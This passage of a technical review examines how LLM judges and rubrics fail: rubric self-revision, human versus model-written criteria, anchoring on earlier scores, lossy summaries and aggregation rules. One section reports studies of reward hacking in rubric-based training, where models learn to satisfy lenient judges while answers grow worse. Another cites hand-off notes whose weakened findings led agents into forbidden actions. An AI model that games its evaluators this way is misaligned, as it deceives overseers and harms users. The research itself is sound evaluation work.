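| The original reply | Bad | A, B, C | 1/3 each |
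| Mentions a pharmacist and paracetamol, but not bleeding | Bad | A | A gets 1 |
| Warns about bleeding and mentions a pharmacist | Good | C | C gets 1 |

A gets credit for catching 1⅓ bad replies, and it has to stay because only it catches the second reply. B gets credit for a third of a reply, but removing it would change no verdict. C gets the same credit as B but also all the blame for failing a good reply, so the rubric would be better without it.

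Self-review tended to delete checks like A. Across 12 series of revisions, it removed 186 checks, of which 78 had caught something no other check caught. Only two had contributed to failing a correct report.

The shares of blame have to be recalculated after every change. After Opus's four rounds on the payroll account, three checks each failed all three correct reports, so each check got a third of the blame for each report, or one report's worth in total (3 × 1/3). Deleting one check would not have let any of the reports pass, because they would still have failed the other two.

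The method also assumes little rubric interference. In this task, lengthening or shortening the list changed 2.1% to 3.5% of answers, about as many as rerunning the same rubric (up to 3.2%).

Asgari and colleagues used these quantities to build a gate that accepts or rejects each proposed revision. The gate blocks the deletion of any check that catches something no other check does, and blocks any new check that fails a correct report in the labelled sample. These rules didn't protect the open question about other weaknesses, because each account had only one labelled report that needed it, and Asgari and colleagues withheld that report's label when scoring it to keep the test fair. They therefore also froze every check that came from a person or from labels. With both protections, nine of ten series stayed within five points of their starting quality.

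This preserves an existing standard but doesn't produce a new one. With the gate protecting it, the hand-written rubric still passed correct reports and still missed all 12 unexpected omissions.

### Rubrics from people and from models

Strictness matters less when a judge only has to choose the better of two answers, because a check that both answers fail doesn't favour either one. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested rubrics this way on 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences. Annotators wrote a rubric of two to ten yes/no checks from each instruction, without seeing the answers. The judges then chose between the answers with no rubric, a model-written rubric, or the human one.

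| Judge | No rubric | Rubric the judge wrote | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Guessing would score 50%. The low figures in the first column partly reflect the choice of pairs, since the benchmark favours cases where the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. But the pairs were the same for every judge in every column, and human rubrics added 22 to 28 points over model-written ones across seven judges. Extra computation didn't help GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy slipped from 48.0% to 46.8% when it sampled 32 rubrics instead of four. Newer judges may do better, but among those tested, the gap between human and model-written rubrics was nearly as wide for the strongest as for the weakest.

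Five methods of generating rubrics recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and most of the criteria they generated matched no human one. One user asked how much 120,000 would save over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it, while the model-written rubric checked the arithmetic under an assumed rate. As a result, an answer that asked for the rate won under the human rubric, and an answer that assumed 3% won under the model-written one.

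Each rubric's verdict here is correct by its own standard. Some users would probably prefer a rough figure, as long as the assumption was clear. The human rubric adds the annotators' view that guessing is worse than asking, which also underlies the preference labels. Checking more carefully with the model's rubric would not have produced that view.

Good criteria don't guarantee a good verdict, either. In one case, a judge noted that both answers broke a mandatory requirement, then counted the remaining criteria and picked the answer that met more of them.

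### Criterion scores and overall preference

Even when experts write the criteria, scores on those criteria may not match experts' preferences. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using 30 legal tasks and 51 practising lawyers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to each task at three levels of quality, following instructions to vary traits such as depth, precision and nuance. For some tasks the lawyers scored the answers on an expert-written rubric, and for others they picked the better answer from each pair.

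| Measure | Rubric scores | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| The answer from the higher level wins | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The rank correlations exaggerate the difference. They come from pooling many lawyers' judgments and then ranking only three levels, so individual errors largely cancel out. A method that is right two times in three can therefore produce a nearly perfect order. The first row shows how often individual comparisons came out as intended, and the advantage there is about 13 points.

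Much of that advantage may come from length. The higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of the original comparisons, so a lawyer who always chose the longer answer would have matched the intended order almost every time. Yang and colleagues then regenerated the weaker answer in 300 of the pairs to make it the longer one, and had lawyers judge those pairs again. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

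They split the effect with a simple model in which L is the advantage of being longer and Q is everything else:

before: 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

after: 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

This gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so about two-thirds of the preference above chance is associated with length. Without the length effect, the excellent answer would win 57% of the time. That isn't far above the 54% for rubrics, though the figures come from different sets of comparisons. A preference for longer answers isn't necessarily a bias, since a fuller legal analysis takes more words. Regenerating the weaker answers may also have changed their quality.

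The rubrics had a different problem. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels on a single criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. The criteria mostly recorded whether an answer contained particular points, and a shallow answer can contain many of the same points as a deep one. The lawyers may have scored those points well. The study shows that rubric scores and preferences can rank the same kind of work differently, but it doesn't show which of them a client should trust.

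### When the scores become rewards

A flawed rubric does more damage in training than in evaluation, because training on its scores can teach the model to exploit the flaws. Developers still use rubrics because much useful work has no answer that a program can check, and the alternative is often a single score from 1 to 10.

The case for rubric rewards rests largely on experiments in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). For each medical or scientific question, a model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 weighted criteria. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then trained on the resulting rewards. The best version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench than the same model trained on a plain 1-to-10 score. It also improved by up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test, so the gain wasn't confined to tests graded with rubrics.

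In another comparison, training with human-written rubrics led to a HealthBench score of 34.8%. Model-written rubrics led to 35.9% when the model writing them was given a reference answer and 32.0% when it wasn't. This fits the results on security reports, where a model wrote much better checks once it had evidence of the intended standard.

However, the best version had the judge read all the criteria and give one overall score, which worked better than judging each criterion independently and adding up the results. The experiments therefore provide more support for writing down the criteria than for judging them separately.

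Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied what models learn from such rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they had three leading models check the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. They counted a mark as wrong if all three models rejected it.

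With the weak judge, the share of new credits on medical questions that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% during training. Part of that rise could be because genuine improvements were running out. But the model also lost a quarter of its earlier gain on HealthBench. With the stronger judge, the share of new credits that were wrong stayed between 15% and 21%.

Criteria with several parts accounted for 36% of the 53,447 wrong credits. Suppose a criterion requires a reply to warn about bleeding and tell the patient to ask a pharmacist. A reply that only mentions the pharmacist should fail, but the judge gives it full credit. Splitting the criterion in two would prevent this mistake, but the reply would still get half the points without the bleeding warning, which matters more.

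In the remaining errors, judges credited content that an answer only implied (35%) or accepted something merely related to the requirement (29%). These proportions barely changed during training or between judges. The model seems to have found more gaps of the same kinds rather than new kinds.

A better judge can't fix a gap in the rubric. After training with the stronger judge, the three leading models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for containing something, because it is far easier to list what a good answer includes than to list every way it could go wrong.

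*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result and attributes more of it to adding up separate scores. Training raised a small model's HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on doctor-written criteria that weren't used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria for that case. One criterion was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in the text.

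An experiment on the untrained model's answers shows why. Deleting the most important recommendation from an answer lowered its reward by only 0.9 points, while naming one more item from the checklist raised it by 7.3. If the chatbot in the medicines example had trained on such a reward, it would have gained more from mentioning extra facts about warfarin than from keeping the bleeding warning. When the judge instead scored the same list as a whole during training, the result on the doctors' criteria was 36.7, recovering nearly 40% of the loss. Much of the loss could still come from incomplete rubrics, the explanation Mahmoud and colleagues favour.

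Some gaps in a rubric can be found before training begins. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes bad answers that satisfy every criterion, and another repairs the rubric so that those answers no longer satisfy it. One such answer correctly named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia. Scoring with the repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go.

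Differences in procedure may explain why this seems to contradict the finding that self-review makes rubrics worse. Here a repair begins with a specific bad answer that got full marks, whereas Asgari and colleagues asked for general improvements. The tests also differ, and choosing between two answers wouldn't reveal a check that fails every good answer, since both answers would lose the same point.

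## What later calls receive from earlier ones

A judge can apply even a well-written rubric only to the material in its prompt, and in many systems an earlier call produced that material. In a typical pipeline, one call extracts or summarises the important parts of a long answer, a second scores the result, and a third reviews the score.

Suppose such a pipeline judges the medicines reply, and the second call gives it 5 out of 5 because every statement is true. If the third call's prompt puts "Score: 5" before the reply, anchoring may raise the third call's verdict. The first call can cause a different problem if it shortens the patient's question to "asks about ibuprofen for knee pain", which leaves out the warfarin.

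The obvious remedies conflict. Passing on less protects later calls from earlier verdicts, while passing on more protects them from missing evidence.

### An earlier score in the prompt

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, measured how an earlier score affects eight judges. They had GPT-5.2 write one answer to each of 20 tasks, with five tasks each in summarising, code review, creative writing and factual questions. They asked for competent but unexceptional work. The judges scored each answer from 0 to 5 and needed to give at least 4 to accept it. The answers stayed the same throughout, but the prompt came in three versions:

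1. The task, the answer and the rubric.
2. The same text, plus a note that the answer was a revision.
3. The same text, plus the revision note, an attempt number and an earlier score.

A program picked the earlier score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it was always a failing mark and was unrelated to the answer's quality. The judges weren't told this. The set-up imitates systems that send rejected work back for revision and then score it again. Kapetanovic and colleagues made 100 calls for each combination of judge, task, prompt and temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is). Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a valid score.

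The table compares the third prompt with the first:

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

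Scores from seven of the eight judges fell by more than the choice of tasks would explain. Llama-3.1-8B was the exception. The drop for Llama-3.3-70B was too small to matter much, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted far fewer of the same answers. Scores fell least on code review, by an average of 0.05 points, compared with about 0.3 for the other three kinds of task.

It's less clear whether the size of the earlier score matters. In one creative-writing task, the chance that GPT-4.1's score began with a 5 fell from 93% to zero, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. In a summarising task, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 for every extra point in the earlier score. Its score seems to have depended on just the presence of a failing mark in the first task, and partly on the size of the earlier score in the second.

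### Wrong labels, reasoning and warnings

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested labels on 441 items from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had sorted each item into one of three classes. An older classifier had got 219 of them right and 222 wrong, and GPT-4.1 then judged them all.

The prompt contained either no label or a wrong one. The wrong label came from the classifier for the 222 errors and from the researchers for the other 219 items. The researchers also tried two extra instructions, one telling the judge to analyse the item step by step before deciding and the other warning it to disregard earlier scores and similar metadata.

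| Instruction | Earlier errors corrected: no label shown | Earlier errors corrected: wrong label shown | Accuracy on the other items: no label shown | Accuracy on the other items: wrong label shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 11.3% | 76.3% | 68.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 36.9% | 22.5% | 68.0% | 62.6% |
| Warning | 29.7% | 22.5% | 74.4% | 74.4% |

Without extra instructions, the wrong label roughly halved the number of corrections. It also introduced new mistakes. Of the other 219 items, GPT-4.1 had classified 167 correctly without a label, and it switched to the assigned wrong label on 17 of those 167.

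The second judgment wasn't independent even with the label hidden, however. GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong label as the older classifier on 65.8% of the 222 errors when that label was hidden, and showing it raised this to 81.5%. Most of the repeated mistakes were therefore ones the two models would have shared anyway.

The warning worked well on the 219 items, where the wrong label no longer reduced accuracy overall, although the estimate is uncertain by about five points either way. It worked less well on the 222 errors, where showing the label still cost seven points. In a separate test on one summarising task, it didn't reduce the effect of an earlier score at all:

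| Instruction | Score with no history | Score with an earlier failing mark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

With the warning, GPT-4.1's score no longer depended on how low the earlier mark was, but including a mark still lowered the score by almost half a point.

Reasoning widened the gap because it raised the score when there was no history but barely changed it when there was an earlier mark. This is probably because the earlier mark is already in the context when the judge starts to reason, so it can affect the analysis as well as the final mark. A judge that begins with a failing mark can usually find some fault under each criterion. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) also found that reasoning prompts didn't reliably protect models from their peers' wrong answers.

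The written reasoning may not reveal the influence either. *Context Over Content* (2026) reports that changing one sentence in the judge's instructions, about the consequences of its verdict, affected the verdicts. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning didn't mention the sentence in any of 4,560 judgments.

Kapetanovic and colleagues can't separate the effect of the earlier score from that of the attempt number, because their third prompt added both. A prompt with an irrelevant number in the same place would help separate them. Every earlier score was a failing mark, so the results also don't show whether a 5 would make a judge more lenient, as might happen with the medicines reply. Each task had only one answer, and the tests of labels and instructions used only GPT-4.1. Newer judges may respond differently from the eight in the table.

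### Checking a draft without seeing it

If an earlier answer makes later ones more like it, a checking call may do better without seeing that answer. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) tested this with Llama 65B, a model now several generations old, in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. The model drafted an answer, wrote questions to check the facts in it, answered those questions, and revised the draft.

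In one of the paper's examples, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York, but when asked separately where she was born, it correctly said Chicago. Similarly, only about 17% of the names in Llama's lists of this kind were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly.

Dhuliawala and colleagues varied what the model could see while it answered the check questions:

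| How the model answered the check questions | Correct names in lists by birthplace | Correct names in harder lists | Supported facts in biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 17% | 12% | 55.9% |
| In one call with the draft | 29% | 15% | 60.8% |
| All together, without the draft | 36% | 21% | not tested |
| One call per question, without the draft | 32% | 22% | 63.7% |
| One call per question, then a comparison with the draft | not tested | not tested | 71.4% |

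Hiding the draft improved scores on both kinds of list, but putting each question in its own call added almost nothing on the harder lists and lowered the score on the easier ones. Much of the benefit therefore came from withholding the earlier answer, which can take as few as two calls.

A question can also reveal the draft's answer. "Was Clinton born in New York?" contains the claim it is meant to check, while "Where was Clinton born?" doesn't. In the separate calls, 22% of the names on the harder lists were correct with open questions, compared with 19% with yes/no questions. Models tended to agree with the claim in a yes/no question whether or not it was true.

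Adding a call that compared the blind answers with the draft produced the best biographies. The average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3, so the model partly improved its score by saying less. But multiplying the averages suggests that most of the facts it removed were unsupported. Those fell from about seven to three or four per biography, while supported facts fell from about 9.3 to 8.8.

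*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. When the model reviewed a piece twice in the same conversation, with the first review visible, the second review had an F1 of 21.7%. A review in a fresh session that contained only the piece had an F1 of 28.6%.

A single review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, not significantly different from the fresh session's 28.6%, so this doesn't show that fresh sessions are always better. The problem was reviewing a second time with the first review still in view. Only 21.0% of the second review's findings matched a planted error, compared with 26.2% for a single review. The study is small, and Song withdrew some broader claims after finding that the records of one run were unreliable. The two kinds of review also differed in language.

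A later paper by Song (2026), *When Does a Second Model Help?*, mentions a pilot in which later stages could see earlier conclusions and simply confirmed them. Song doesn't rely on that result, but it is what you would expect from anchoring.

### What gets lost in a summary

Leaving an earlier verdict out of the prompt doesn't help if the evidence is left out too. In the children's game of telephone, a message changes as it passes between players. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of the game in which language models translated documents out of English and back again, up to 100 times.

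In one original news story, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car. After the story had been translated into Thai and back ten times, a bus had been fined instead. After 50 times, the bus had received compensation. Translating through French caused much less distortion. Lower temperatures and stricter instructions also reduced distortion, while repeated rephrasing in English caused some too.

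Judging pipelines have far fewer stages than this experiment, and its models had only seven to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much a typical pipeline would lose, but it shows how one small change can become the starting point for another.

Even a single summary can lose the decisive fact. He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, studied systems in which one model condenses a document and another answers questions from the summary. They describe this as a chain:

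X → Z → Y

X is the document, Z the summary and Y the answer, so the second model never sees the document itself.

This makes the choice of summariser important. On questions about medical records, replacing a one-billion-parameter summariser with a seven-billion-parameter one raised accuracy by 60%. Enlarging the model that read the summary from 70 to 405 billion parameters raised it by at most 12%. Developers often use a cheap model to summarise and an expensive one to reach the verdict, but the reverse may work better.

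Of the summaries that failed, 36.3% contained a wrong answer, 33.3% contained no answer, and 30.4% contained only part of the necessary information.

Summarising can also help. The best summaries of medical records led to answers four points more accurate than GPT-4o's answers without a summariser. But the summariser in these tests was always given the question. A call told only to "list the medical claims" in the medicines reply is unlikely to mention that the patient takes warfarin, whereas one told to gather anything relevant to this patient's safety probably would.

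Summaries can lose restrictions even when they keep ordinary facts. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well summaries preserve restrictions on the use of private information, such as "for the coordinator only". Each restriction scored from 0 if it disappeared to 1 if it survived intact. The average was about 0.80 in summaries without a length limit and 0.57 in summaries of at most 25 words, while ordinary facts survived almost completely. The paper studied privacy, but a summariser might also drop a medical restriction such as "unless you take warfarin", because it too is a short phrase that limits a longer statement.

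A later call can also receive a weakened version of a finding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer who finds that a document lacks the security approval required before anyone can send it. The hand-off note describes the approval as a formality, and the next agent asks to send the document. In the medicines pipeline, "reject, because the reply omits a serious risk of bleeding" might become "could say more about bleeding".

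Sun and colleagues tested 64 notes twice each. With the notes unchanged, the next agent recognised the obstacle 6.2% of the time and chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. Restoring the full finding raised recognition to 99.2% and eliminated forbidden actions. In a related test, restoring only the instruction to stop also eliminated forbidden actions, while restoring only the missing requirement left them at 73.4%.

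These rates come from a stress test. Many of the notes came from situations designed to weaken the finding, and under the next agent's instructions, caveats alone were no reason to stop. The fix also creates a problem for judging, because a clear "reject" is the kind of verdict that anchors a reviewer. An agent that has to act on a finding needs it stated at full strength, but a judge that has to check it may do better to see the evidence first.

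### Going back to the original

Longer pipelines often build each summary on the previous one. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured the resulting loss in 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. One agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. For comparison, a chain of eight agents played one round each, passing on a note of up to 300 characters. Depending on the model, the notes lost between 19% and 48% of what an agent gained from its history.

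When Liu let each writer read the full record of earlier rounds, notes still limited to 300 characters recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where it was greatest. The limit wasn't the main problem, since a person could state all the rules of a world in that space. Telling the writers to record evidence or keep a structured list made little difference.

These agents were learning rules rather than judging work, but a judging pipeline can have the same problem. A detail may seem unimportant until a later call finds something that makes it relevant. For example, the patient's warfarin may not stand out until a later call finds the ibuprofen. That call can recover the earlier detail if the original conversation is still available, but not if the pipeline kept only the latest summary and that summary left it out.

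Software can also remove evidence before any model sees it. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) points out that an agent's software may shorten a tool's output or drop older parts of a conversation to stay within a limit. These losses are systematic. A rule that keeps only the start of each document, for example, would remove every warning printed at the end.

Such gaps are easy to miss because a judge can appear to catch faults that its input doesn't show. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in the records of a simulated support desk. Four types of fault changed what the agent did but not its final reply. A judge given only the customer's request and the final reply still flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, depending on the type of fault.

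The judge would have flagged the same share of runs without the faults, since it received the same text either way. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the share of clean runs that a judge flags from the share of faulty runs that it flags, and here the result is zero. When prompted to check each step, the same model flagged all of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. Developers can test a summarising stage by planting an error in the original and seeing whether the final verdict changes.

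### When an earlier verdict is useful

The random scores in the anchoring experiment contained no information, so an ideal judge would have ignored them. Real verdicts usually contain some, so a reviewer that doesn't receive them may overlook a dangerous omission that an earlier call found.

The label experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues could measure only the harm from showing labels, because it never showed a correct one. If the company had passed on all 441 of the classifier's original labels, the 222 wrong ones would have reduced corrections from 48 to 25. To make up for those 23 lost corrections, the 219 right labels would have had to raise GPT-4.1's correct answers on those items from 167 to 190, or from 76% to 87%.

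That is possible. Showing GPT-4.1 the classifier's wrong labels made it agree with them 16 points more often, and a similar effect from the right labels would have more than offset the loss. But the wrong labels the researchers assigned raised agreement by only seven points, and an effect of that size from the right labels would not have been enough. Whether to show earlier verdicts therefore depends on how often they are right and how strongly they influence the judge.

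Hiding actual evidence does clearer harm. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had four small judge models rate answers already known to be right or wrong. On a 1-to-5 scale, right answers scored an average of 1.59 points higher than wrong ones. When the prompt included the correct answer for comparison, the gap grew to 3.30 points.

They also had six judges rate the same answers with and without seeing a discussion in which six people gave their own answers to the question. Some judges reacted in opposite directions. On one set of questions, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when everyone in the discussion was right and lower ones when everyone was wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse, and Qwen2.5-7B barely changed. A developer therefore can't correct for a visible discussion by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

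An earlier score can also help when it was given to a different piece of work. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026), judges scored four answers to each question, and the test was whether the best one came first. Adding one scored example from another question raised accuracy by one to two points. An example from a different category also worked, which suggests that the judge mainly learned from it how to use the scale. Averaging the scores from eight calls raised accuracy much more, and adding the example then made almost no difference.

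Verdicts on other cases can mislead as well. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) found that the recorded outcomes and the facts of past cases pushed new decisions in opposite directions. A past approval makes another approval more likely, but an unusually strong past case can make the new one look weak by comparison.

The same thing can happen by accident when a judge works through a batch in one conversation, since its earlier verdicts stay in the context. *AMEL* (2026) reports that three small models answered "no" more and more often over a batch that began with clear positives and ended with clear negatives, but even a perfect judge would have shown that trend. When the order was mixed, the trend disappeared, although the verdicts still leaned towards "no".

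### A blind judgment first

Forensic scientists face the same conflict between bias and missing information. Knowing that a suspect has confessed may lead a fingerprint examiner to see a match in a smudged print, but the examiner still needs the suspect's prints to make a comparison. Sequential unmasking deals with this by having the examiner study the crime-scene print and write down its features before seeing the suspect's prints. Any other relevant information follows in a fixed order, and the examiner records every change to the original findings. The confession can stay hidden throughout, because it has no bearing on whether the prints match.

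*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a similar procedure for human reviewers who check whether patients qualify for clinical trials. They first gave their own verdict. If it differed from the reference verdict, they saw that verdict and the reasoning of the five judges behind it. They could revise their own verdict, stand by it or call the case ambiguous, and their instructions said that standing by it was not a mistake.

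Recording the first verdict also makes agreement easier to interpret. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) calls it an "endorsement" when a doctor sees a machine's verdict and doesn't object, and a "measurement" when the doctor answers without seeing it. Two measurements that agree are stronger evidence than one measurement plus an endorsement.

Guerra and colleagues suggest that language-model judges follow the same order, first rating blind and then reporting whether the extra context changes the rating, but they haven't tested this as a remedy. The biography experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues offers some support, since its best result came from answering blind and then comparing those answers with the draft.

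The procedure is in one way easier with models than with people, because a developer can leave earlier findings out of a new call, whereas an examiner can't forget a confession. For the medicines reply, one call could judge the full conversation without any earlier scores. Another could compare that verdict with the earlier findings and check each disagreement against the original text. Since the comparing call receives both verdicts, it may still favour one for the wrong reason. A developer can test for this by occasionally replacing the earlier verdict with a wrong one and counting how often the comparing call adopts it.

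## Combining partial verdicts into one

Even if every call judges its own part correctly, the final verdict depends on the rule that combines the parts.

### The same answers under different rules

Suppose a judge assesses the original reply about medicines and a curt alternative: "No. Ibuprofen and warfarin together can cause serious bleeding." A developer has weighted each criterion by importance.

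| Criterion | Weight | Original reply | Curt reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every statement is true | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Warns about the risk of bleeding | 5 | No | Yes |
| Tells the patient to ask a doctor or pharmacist | 2 | No | No |
| Is clear | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Is courteous | 1 | Yes | No |

Each reply meets three criteria and fails two. These are the results under the main aggregation rules:

| Rule | Original reply | Curt reply |
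|---|---|---|
| Every criterion must pass | Fails | Fails |
| At most one failure | Fails | Fails |
| At most two failures | Passes | Passes |
| Majority of criteria | Passes | Passes |
| Weighted sum, pass mark 60% | Fails with 42% | Passes with 75% |
| A final model call reads the five answers | Up to the model | Up to the model |

The rules that only count failures give both replies the same result, although one of them could put the patient in hospital. The weighted sum gives different results, with 5 of the 12 points for the original reply and 9 for the curt reply. With equal weights, both replies would score 60%. Equal weights are the usual choice, according to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026). In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, human annotators set the weights instead.

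Equal weights don't always give criteria equal influence. Some systems replace yes and no with a score based on the judge's probability for each answer. Suppose meeting one criterion raises its score from 0.1 to 0.9, and meeting another raises its score from 0.4 to 0.6. The judge is right about both, but meeting the first adds four times as much to the total. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) identifies this problem in rubric-based training.

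A final model call can put a bleeding warning ahead of courtesy for this patient, even if nobody has set weights. But the developer can't recompute its verdict by hand, and a rerun may give a different one. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results with a single overall score, which needs no tuned weights but leaves no partial verdicts to inspect.

Adjusting how much each criterion counts may not help much. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's answers fixed, and found that neither a different weighting scheme nor a hierarchy of criteria improved results consistently. One likely reason is that a response that scores well under one sensible set of weights usually scores well under another. Replacing the sum with a rule that lets a single failure decide the verdict is a much bigger change.

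### Criteria that have to hold together

A weighted sum lets an answer make up for a serious failure with easy points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a compromise that sorts the criteria into a few groups. An answer gets a group's total weight only if it meets every criterion in that group, and its score is the weight it gets divided by the total weight of all the groups.

In the medicines example, one group could contain truth and the bleeding warning (weight 8), another the advice to ask a professional (2), and a third clarity and courtesy (2). The original reply would then score 17% and the curt one 67%. If the developer moved the advice to ask a professional into the first group, the curt reply would score 0% and lose to the original. The grouping is therefore part of the standard, as the criteria are.

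In the medical training described earlier, adding up separate scores cut the model's result on the doctors' criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. Changing the weights left it at 25.3. Grouping the same criteria without rewording them raised it to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss.

It's unclear how much of this gain comes from the all-or-nothing rule. The judge gave one verdict per group, so grouping also changed how many criteria it considered at once. The paper's full method, which rewrites each group as a single description, scored 36.8 with all-or-nothing credit and 36.3 with partial credit. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points.

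### Ten checks that each make a few mistakes

When every check must pass, a good answer gets through only if none of the checks wrongly fails it. If check i wrongly fails a share e_i of good answers, and the errors are independent, the share that pass is

P(pass) = (1 − e_1) × (1 − e_2) × … × (1 − e_n)

For ten checks that each err 5% of the time, this gives the 60% mentioned at the start (0.95^10). Allowing one failure adds the cases where exactly one check errs:

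0.95^10 + 10 × 0.05 × 0.95^9 ≈ 91%

Errors are often correlated, however. An unusual turn of phrase may confuse every check on the same reply. In a simple model of this, the ten checks either all err together or all get it right on a share ρ of the replies, and err independently on the rest. The correlation between any two checks is then ρ, and

P(pass) = ρ × 0.95 + (1 − ρ) × 0.95^10

The table also applies this model to a bad reply whose flaw three checks could catch, each with a 70% chance.

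| Correlation ρ | Good replies that pass all ten checks | Good replies that fail at most one | Bad replies that at least one of three checks catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 91% | 97% |
| 0.25 | 69% | 92% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 93% | 84% |
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 70% |

When the checks' errors are positively correlated, more good replies pass because the mistakes fall on fewer of them. More bad replies also pass, because the checks tend to miss the same flaws. At a correlation of 1, ten checks do no better than one. At the opposite extreme, where no two of the ten checks wrongly reject the same good reply, only half of the good replies pass.

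Asgari and colleagues tested the multiplication rule on 12 versions of their security rubrics. Multiplying the checks' pass rates within each account predicted, to within two percentage points, the share of correct reports that passed. This isn't strong evidence that the checks' errors are independent, because each account had only three correct reports. A check that demands something the task didn't ask for may well fail all three, which makes the product zero. That prediction is correct whether or not the other checks' errors are independent.

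### Tolerating one failure

In the same study, allowing one failed check raised the pass rate for the 36 correct reports from 5.6% to 69.4%, because 23 of them had failed only one check. Three rounds of having a model reword the checks had left the pass rate at 5.6%.

Allowing one failed check would have done more harm with a better rubric. After Opus used labelled reports to revise its draft rubric, all 72 flawed reports failed it, but 24 of them failed only one check. Allowing one failure would have let those 24 pass, along with at most six additional correct reports. Tolerance works well when checks make scattered mistakes or overlap, but badly when each check detects a different serious flaw. The check for the bleeding warning is of that second kind, so a developer could make it compulsory and allow failures only among the others.

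In the earlier comparison with human annotators, which used a dataset called RAGTruth, lengthening the list of general checks mostly made the judge reject good work:

| What the judge used | Faithful responses passed | Unfaithful responses caught |
|---|---|---|
| No checks, one free-form verdict | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| Three checks | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| Six checks | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| Ten checks | 41.2% | 95.0% |

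A single check, for inferences that go beyond the source, failed 21 or 22 of the 40 faithful answers to questions, depending on the run. More faithful responses passed with the paragraph version (75.0%). Asgari and colleagues think this is because one borderline inference no longer caused an otherwise faithful answer to fail.

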